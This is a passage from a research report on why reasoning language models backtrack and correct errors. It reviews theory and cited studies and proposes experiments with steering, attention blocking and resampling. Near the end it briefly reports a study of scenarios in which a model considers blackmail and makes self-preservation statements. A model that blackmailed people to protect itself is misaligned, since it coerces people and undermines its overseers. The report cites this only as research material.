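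*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀).

*K* is large when the same changes to the weights affect both outputs. If reward makes "Wait" more likely after 398, this formula gives how much more likely it becomes after a wrong product in another problem. The size of this effect depends on what the base model has already learned.

The approximation describes pretraining poorly, because internal features hardly change under it. But Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear in this sense. If the same holds for reasoning training, reward could strengthen the use of existing features but not create new ones. That would fit the evidence that base models already contain parts of the mechanism, and Ye and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning failed to teach self-correction to a model that had seen only correct solutions. However, a long reinforcement-learning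 run may move the weights too far for the approximation to work.

During pretraining, a model predicts text that people wrote. When it reasons, it continues from its own text, including its mistakes, over thousands of tokens. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* compares this to training a self-driving car only on good driving, so it learns little about how to return to the centre of the lane. Small departures from familiar text can therefore lead to larger ones.

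Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch by training on the model's own traces, but it makes the theory harder because every update changes the traces the model learns from next. A thinking model can also copy a number it wrote 3,000 tokens earlier, a dependence that the mathematical models of revision largely leave out. Simon and colleagues name context length as one of several quantities that theorists could take to infinity to simplify attention, but it is still unclear how these limits interact.

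A theory of the representation would have to supply information about correctness in a form that the theory of reward could use, so progress on each link separately would not be enough.

### Objections about level and data

One objection is that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs study at several levels. To physics and biology they add psychology, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and they see interpretability, the biology, as connecting the other two. They accept that building up to large language models will take considerable time, but expect theories of small parts of the system to be useful by themselves before then.

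The reply is a reasonable defence of the field, but it leaves out much of what an explanation of self-correction would need. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that functions with meaning are hard to describe mathematically, and give the example of writing a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. Recognising that a step in an argument doesn't follow is similarly hard to describe. A formula can define an error exactly in modular addition, but no comparable formula exists for a flawed argument in ordinary language.

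Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data, not of deep learning. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, one for the structure in the data and one for how a network learns it. They point to regularities that many datasets share, such as the power law that word frequencies follow and the hierarchical structure of images and text. The objection is strong for self-correction, because how often a model writes "wait" depends mostly on the text it learned from, so no theory of the learning rule alone could predict it. The relevant structure is when people retract a step and what they write next, which is much more specific than word frequency.

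### A critical review and a partial change of mind

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommended the paper as an overview but said it made a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. The news aggregator PulseAugur credits the post to a user named LawrenceC, who thought learning mechanics had mostly explained phenomena researchers already knew about. The main practical exceptions are rules for scaling up hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which engineers could also find by experiment or with toy models.

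The review also argues that uncovering the algorithm a particular network has learned isn't a goal of learning mechanics. If so, the field excludes the third meaning of "account for" from the start. The review's claim goes a little too far, because Simon and colleagues count the work on modular addition as part of their field. But it fairly describes what the field can offer for any network as complex as a thinking model.

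A commenter drew a different conclusion from the same record, arguing that if sophisticated theories of learning still connect so poorly with the leading models, the missing complexity probably lies in the data. LawrenceC replied that generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and asked why a theory of data should prove more useful in practice. Neither argument settles whether a theory of self-correction is possible. The commenter also noted that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, yet it isn't clear how anyone could determine this in advance from the loss functions of the three tasks. A theory of self-correction would face the same problem in predicting whether learning to correct arithmetic helps a model correct proofs.

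A few days later, LawrenceC published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which reconsiders the theory of infinitely wide networks. LawrenceC had mainly known the version that divides the output of *N* neurons by √*N*. Each neuron then changes less during training as *N* grows, and an infinitely wide network learns no new features. Mean-field theory divides by *N* instead, so each neuron has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink as *N* grows, and the network does learn features.

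LawrenceC had also credited the best-known result, a rule for transferring learning rates from small to large networks, to one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang. On reading further, LawrenceC found that Yang's work built on earlier studies of how signals travel through wide networks. At least one tradition in deep learning theory had therefore made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held in practice.

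The retraction was only partial, as LawrenceC still considered it far from established that a theory will explain why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns. The question about features matters most for self-correction, because a theory can predict the right learning rate for a large model without predicting whether that model will represent 398 as a mistake.

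## Experiments that would separate the four explanations

We can't yet use theory to decide between the four explanations, so we need experiments. The five experiments in the table would separate causes of backtracking that tend to occur together in unaltered traces. The designs are this report's proposals, although researchers have already tried parts of each. Each cell gives the prediction of one explanation in its pure form.

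| Experiment | Error monitor | Confidence | Recomputation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong digit, with high or low confidence | More backtracking after the wrong digit, even at equal confidence | More backtracking at low confidence, and no effect of the digit at equal confidence | Repairs succeed about as often as fresh attempts at the step | No firm prediction |
| Suppress backtracking and score wrong traces separately | Removing the error signal prevents corrections | Raising confidence prevents corrections | Corrections continue wherever the model still recalculates | Corrections continue as before |
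| Block attention to the original numbers or to the wrong result | Hiding the wrong result prevents backtracking | Blocking matters only if it changes confidence | Hiding the original numbers prevents repair, but hiding the wrong result doesn't | Neither block changes the phrases much |
| Force or delete "Wait" | The word leads to revision mainly after errors | The word leads to little checking when confidence is high | The word helps only if a new calculation follows | The word doesn't change the answer |
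| Train with and without corrections | The model learns to backtrack after new kinds of error | The model learns to backtrack when unsure, even after right steps | Working each step twice teaches as much as corrections do | The model learns the phrases but corrects no more errors |

### Separating error from doubt

In the first experiment, researchers would stop a trace at "17 × 24 =" and continue one copy with 408 and another with 398. They would run each copy twice, steering the model towards high confidence in one run and low confidence in the other, using the direction that Cheng and colleagues found. They would then record how often the model backtracks within two sentences and how often it ends up with 408.

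Kou and colleagues have already done the part with right and wrong steps. They analysed it with signal detection theory, which separates how well a signal tells two cases apart from how readily it occurs. If *H* is the share of wrong steps followed by "wait" and *F* the share of right steps followed by it, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A high *d*′ means that the word distinguishes errors well, and a low *c* means that the model writes it readily. During OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, *d*′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word became a better sign of error, and *c* fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model wrote it more readily.

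Suppose the full experiment gave the following invented rates of backtracking for 400 problems.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| After 408 | 10% | 30% |
| After 398 | 40% | 70% |
| *d*′ | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| *c* | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The wrong digit raises backtracking by 30 percentage points at high confidence, with a 95% margin of about 6 points. That would be evidence against the pure confidence explanation, which predicts the same rate after 408 and 398 and therefore a *d*′ of zero. Lower confidence makes the model backtrack much more often but leaves *d*′ almost unchanged, which would be evidence against a monitor that responds only to errors. The results would suggest that the model has an error signal and that confidence sets the threshold for acting on it.

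This reading assumes that the steering equalized confidence. Suppose the model still rated 398 half a point lower than 408 on a ten-point scale, and the steering moved ratings by 4 points. Those 4 points changed backtracking by 20 to 30 percentage points, so the remaining half point could explain only about 3 or 4 of the 30 percentage points of difference in backtracking between the two digits.

The experiment needs two controls: steering of the same strength in a random direction, and a continuation that is correct but unusual, such as "17 × 24 = 816 ÷ 2". If the model writes "Wait" as often after the unusual continuation as after the wrong answer, 398, it is responding to surprise rather than error.

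Researchers could test the recomputation explanation by comparing repairs with fresh attempts at the same product. If the model repairs the wrong answer 398 95% of the time but only 70% of fresh attempts succeed, it must be doing more than trying again. The fresh attempts would have to use the same method as the repairs, because splitting 24 into 20 and 4 makes the product easier to compute. None of these results would count against the habit explanation, since training text could have linked "Wait" to errors, to doubt or to both.

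*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports some evidence that a model's activations can encode an error without its output becoming more uncertain. Four small models, one of them tested both with and without its thinking mode, were given pairs of arithmetic problems that differed only in whether an earlier answer in the context was right. A probe on the activations distinguished the two versions with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. Measures of uncertainty in the output, such as the spread of next-token probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.70 at most, and the thinking model's output was less uncertain after an error.

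The models' activations evidently held information about the error that wasn't in their uncertainty about the next word. But uncertainty about the next word is not the same as confidence in an answer, and the researchers changed neither. Their probe was also close to chance at predicting which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Reading an error signal from the activations therefore can't replace counting backtracks and repairs.

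### Scoring only the traces that need correction

Overall accuracy can rise after revision even when a model is more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. In the rebus study by Guo and colleagues, MiniMax M3 corrected 3.9% of its wrong first answers and made 11.1% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still rose from 10.5% to 12.8% because nearly nine in ten of its first answers were wrong. A model that started at 90% accuracy would lose about 10 points at the same two rates.

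In the second experiment, researchers would stop traces just after the model writes a checkable result, and sort them by whether that result is right. They would continue each trace once normally, once with the error direction removed, once with confidence raised, and once with a random direction removed as a control. They would measure the share of wrong results that the model corrects and the share of right results that it changes to wrong ones.

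If corrections fell clearly along with backtracking, that would count against the habit explanation. If corrections did not fall when the error direction was removed, that would count against the error monitor, provided no other component had taken over. If raising confidence left backtracking after wrong results unchanged, that would count against the confidence explanation. If corrections fell even though the model still redid the calculation, that would count against recomputation. Cheng and colleagues ran the confidence test, but on too few proposals to settle the question.

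*Oops, Wait* (2026) gives a way to choose the stopping points. It tracks the probability of the right answer through a trace and finds where that probability jumps. It calls a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". In a recall, the model has usually reached the solution and is checking or summarizing it. Suppressing recalls can hardly reduce the number of corrections, so an average over both kinds understates how useful backtracking is when an error remains.

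Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, partly allow for this. Their "true-thinking score" makes small changes to the numbers in a step and measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, and average the sizes of the two effects:

score = ½(|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|).

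Suppose a trace correctly gives 408 and then rechecks it. Altering the recheck may have no effect while the first 408 remains. But if the first product is wrong, an intact recheck might raise the probability of 348 from 0.2 to 0.8. The score is the average of the two effects, (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3. It is above zero because the check can correct an error, even though this trace didn't contain one.

Even so, many steps score close to zero. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. Most of these "decorative" steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. This supports the habit explanation for part of a trace, and the finding extends to large recent models.

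However, the score probably underestimates backtracking, because the researchers make the model answer directly after each step. A sentence that only starts a recheck can't affect the answer until the model has done the recheck. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in the 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1. Calculations seemed to matter most when the model had to answer immediately, but when it could finish its reasoning, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more.

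### Solving again or finding the flaw

*Thought Anchors* measures a sentence's importance by resampling. It generates 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, and from the second set it counts only those that replace the sentence with one of different meaning. The more the final answers differ between the two sets, the more important the sentence is. The paper applies this method to 20 traces on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

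One of these problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. It then rechecked by converting the number to 419,430 in decimal and calculated that this needs 19 binary digits. It noted the discrepancy, checked its arithmetic, and then explained the mistake. Because 6 is 110 in binary, the first digit needs only three places. The model had the right answer by about the 41st sentence and the explanation in the 66th, so here it solved the problem again before it found the flaw.

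A trace can't show whether finding the flaw was necessary, so the third experiment changes what the model can read. After 398 appears, researchers would block attention either to 398 or to every copy of 17 and 24, including those in the question. Masking only the question would leave the numbers readable in the reasoning, as it did in the earlier masked-question test. As a control, researchers would block attention to a correct number of the same length at the same distance. They would count backtracks and repairs separately.

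Recomputation would be hard to defend if the model repaired the product equally often without access to 17 and 24, or if hiding only 398 stopped the repair. If an error monitor reads the result, hiding 398 should reduce backtracking, so an unchanged rate would count against that explanation. A block that changed backtracking but not confidence would count against the confidence explanation. A large effect from hiding one number would count against a habit that depends only on the passage's style.

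Chang's method, Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change, provides a way to do the blocking. It selects up to eight uncertain points in a trace, called "pivots", and at these points sets the attention scores for one earlier passage to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights exactly zero. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities move along or against the overall direction of the trace.

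Chang tested the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 on 500 MATH problems. In 355 cases, blocking the passage that the method had linked to a pivot had a larger effect than blocking a random passage of the same length. Chang drew the random passages from anywhere in the trace, so distance from the pivot may explain some of the difference.

Blocking a passage only at the pivot also leaves intact any information that the tokens in between have already picked up from it. If 398 comes ten tokens before "Wait", the error signal may already have reached those tokens. Researchers could run the experiment twice, once blocking the passage from the token directly after 398 and once only at "Wait". A difference between the results would show when the information moves.

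In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to attention after an error, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on sums of two three-digit numbers. For example, in a trace that had just calculated 111 + 400 = 511, they changed the next line from "511 + 30" to "611 + 30". The model gave the sum that follows from the altered number in 21.1% of cases. This rose to 73.3% when they imposed attention patterns from runs without an error, and was 14.7% when they imposed patterns from other runs with an error.

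The model evidently directs its attention differently after an error, and this protects the next result. That is close to what an error monitor would do, at least for planted errors. But the correct 511 was still in the previous line, so the model only had to detect that two numbers differed and use the earlier one. Repeating the experiment on 17 × 24, with no correct copy of the product in the text, would be a harder test.

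Researchers can also remove a failed attempt from the text. *Search, Fail, Recover* describes three ways to continue after a backtrack: discard the failed branch, keep the model's statement that it is going back, or replace the branch with a short summary that identifies the wrong step and explains why the branch failed. If recomputation is the whole explanation, a model should do no better with the summary than with a clean restart. Guo and colleagues found that removing earlier reasoning after a model had noticed a conflict made it less likely to stick with its wrong answer, but improved the repair rate only modestly. The old reasoning had contributed to the failures, but most of the models still lacked what they needed to solve the puzzle after it was removed.

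### Separating "Wait" from the state before it

In a transformer, the activations at one token never depend on later tokens. Researchers can therefore stop a trace just before "Wait" and change the next word while everything before it stays fixed. In the fourth experiment, they would continue one copy of the trace with "Wait," and another with a neutral word such as "Next,". In a third copy, the model would choose its own words but be barred from using a list of backtracking phrases. They would test all three continuations after 398 and again after 408, recording the final answer and any new calculation each time.

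The habit explanation would fail if "Wait," led to more repairs after 398 than "Next," did. If "Wait," caused as much revision after 408 as after 398, the revision would come from the word itself rather than from the error monitor. If the model checked as much at high confidence as at low confidence, that would count against the confidence explanation. Recomputation would not easily explain repairs that appear without any written calculation when the product is too hard for the model to work out in one step.

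Tsui's test of adding "Wait" after an error comes closest to this, but it had no neutral word for comparison.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, instead addressed the question by changing the state. They trained a crosscoder, which finds features shared by two models or specific to one of them, on the 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 and its base model. From 32,768 features, they selected the 50 that most promoted "wait" at the token before it and the 50 that most suppressed it.

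Strengthening features in the suppressing group made the model start over, recall loosely related facts, or wrap up its answer, so the state before the word seems to contain more than a decision to write "Wait". But strengthening several of the promoting features made the model repeat "wait", so those features may represent little more than the word. These examples come from a single prompt, and the steering continued while the model wrote its next sentences, so they don't separate the effect of the state from the effect of the word.

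### Training models with and without corrections

The fifth experiment tests where self-correction comes from. Researchers would train small models from scratch on arithmetic solutions that a program has written and labelled, with the same total amount of text in each of four groups:

- correct solutions only
- solutions with errors, each followed by "Wait" and a correction
- correct solutions with "Wait" scattered through them
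- correct solutions that work each step twice, without any errors

Ye and colleagues compared versions of the first two groups and found a large benefit from corrections. The other two groups would help explain that benefit. If the models trained on corrections fixed more errors than those trained on text with "Wait" scattered through it, that would count against the habit explanation. If they also did clearly better than the models that worked each step twice, recomputation alone would not explain the benefit.

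The test problems should include kinds of error that were absent from the training data. A model with a general error monitor should backtrack more often after these errors than after correct steps. If a model doesn't, that would suggest it has learned only particular patterns. If a model backtracks after errors it is confident about, that would count against the confidence explanation.

The experiment could also test a theory if researchers registered a numerical prediction beforehand. The calculation for outcome-based reward predicts that training makes "Wait" more likely when the chance that an answer is right is below *r*/(1 − *k* + *r*), where *r* is the chance of fixing a wrong answer and *k* is the chance of keeping a right one.

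Suppose *k* is 0.95 for two models, but *r* is 0.20 for the one trained on corrections and 0.05 for the other. The thresholds are then 80% and 50%. Reinforcement learning should make the first model backtrack more, and the second less, after answers that are right about 65% of the time. If both models backtracked more, or both backtracked less, the calculation would be wrong or incomplete. Both models would have to write "Wait" occasionally before reinforcement learning, because the predicted change is close to zero for a word that a model almost never writes.

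Kou and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the group with a scattered "Wait". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter text, but the word also disappeared in a registered control with a much higher limit.

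Reward can therefore eliminate a habit that doesn't help. The result is weaker evidence about useful backtracking, because correct traces would have taught the model to use the word without teaching it to fix errors.

Registering predictions before the experiments matters because almost any outcome can be explained plausibly afterwards. Kou and colleagues predicted that "wait" would lose its connection with errors during reinforcement learning, much as words lose their original meaning when they become grammatical markers, but the connection grew stronger. Goel and colleagues predicted that an error signal lasting over several steps would be a better sign of failure than a single peak, but their data refuted this.

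### Damage from the intervention itself

Steering or blocking can reduce corrections just by damaging the model's arithmetic. When Troitskii and colleagues steered with one of the features that promote "wait", accuracy on 100 MATH problems fell from 81% to 61%, even though they steered only the first 100 tokens. With three of the features that suppress "wait", accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%. If researchers had tested only the first feature, they might have concluded that "wait" states harm reasoning, when steering with that feature may just have disrupted the text.

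Researchers can check whether the intervention impairs arithmetic by asking the model for 17 × 24 in a fresh prompt while the intervention is active. If the model can no longer calculate the product, a fall in corrections would not show that the intervention impaired error detection. Researchers should also try several strengths and layers. Kang and colleagues replaced activations at one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when they intervened in layers 5 to 19, but kept to its original result when they intervened earlier or later.

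It would also help if different methods agreed. Bogdan and colleagues worried that blocking attention forces a model to process input unlike its normal input, so they compared its effects with those of resampling, which doesn't alter the network. The two measures of how one sentence affects another correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This suggests that both methods detect something real, but they will often disagree about particular pairs of sentences. The researchers also say that they did not formally examine error correction, so their case study is only an illustration.

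### Backup components and repeated checks

Ablation can make an important component look useless, because a backup component may take over its function. Kang and colleagues also warn that an intervention can make an unimportant component look important by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Freezing attention, as they did, prevents the model from compensating by redirecting its attention to another source. Removing several candidate components together helps when a signal is duplicated, as Gemma's error signal is. Researchers can also look for compensation directly by recording which components become more active after the ablation.

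The text can also contain backups. If researchers delete "Wait, let me check the product", the model may write "Let me verify this" two lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures this resilience by counting how many times researchers must resample before a sentence's content stays out of the trace. It then estimates the sentence's effect using only continuations in which that content never returns. In scenarios where a model considers blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect, while planning statements took more attempts to remove and had a larger effect.

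For self-correction, that estimate can be biased, because continuations without any further check are not a random sample. A model is more likely to skip checking when the problem is easy or its answer is right, so these continuations might do well even if checking helps. A safer comparison would bar checks in a randomly chosen half of the continuations and keep every continuation in the analysis, including those where the model checks anyway.

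### Using errors the model would make

Most of these experiments start from a wrong number, and if that number is planted, the model may react to it differently than to its own mistakes. Macar and colleagues compared inserted sentences that came from elsewhere with ones that the model itself had produced at that point in the trace. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. The model often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences that didn't fit. The study looked at decisions rather than calculations, but if a model ignored or overwrote a planted 398 in the same way, it would look like self-correction.

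They solve this by sampling many continuations from the model and keeping those with the desired content. For the pencil problem, researchers could stop at "17 × 24 =" and sample the product 200 times. If the model writes 408 in 170 samples, 398 in 12 and other numbers in the rest, both 408 and 398 are its own continuations of the same text, so researchers have a matched pair without inventing an error.

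This procedure selects steps on which the model sometimes fails, which are the steps where self-correction is needed. Reliable models require many samples, since a step that goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts takes about 1,000 samples to yield one error. The two numbers also still differ in probability. In the example, the model writes 408 about 14 times as often as 398, so separating error from surprise still requires the unusual but correct continuation.
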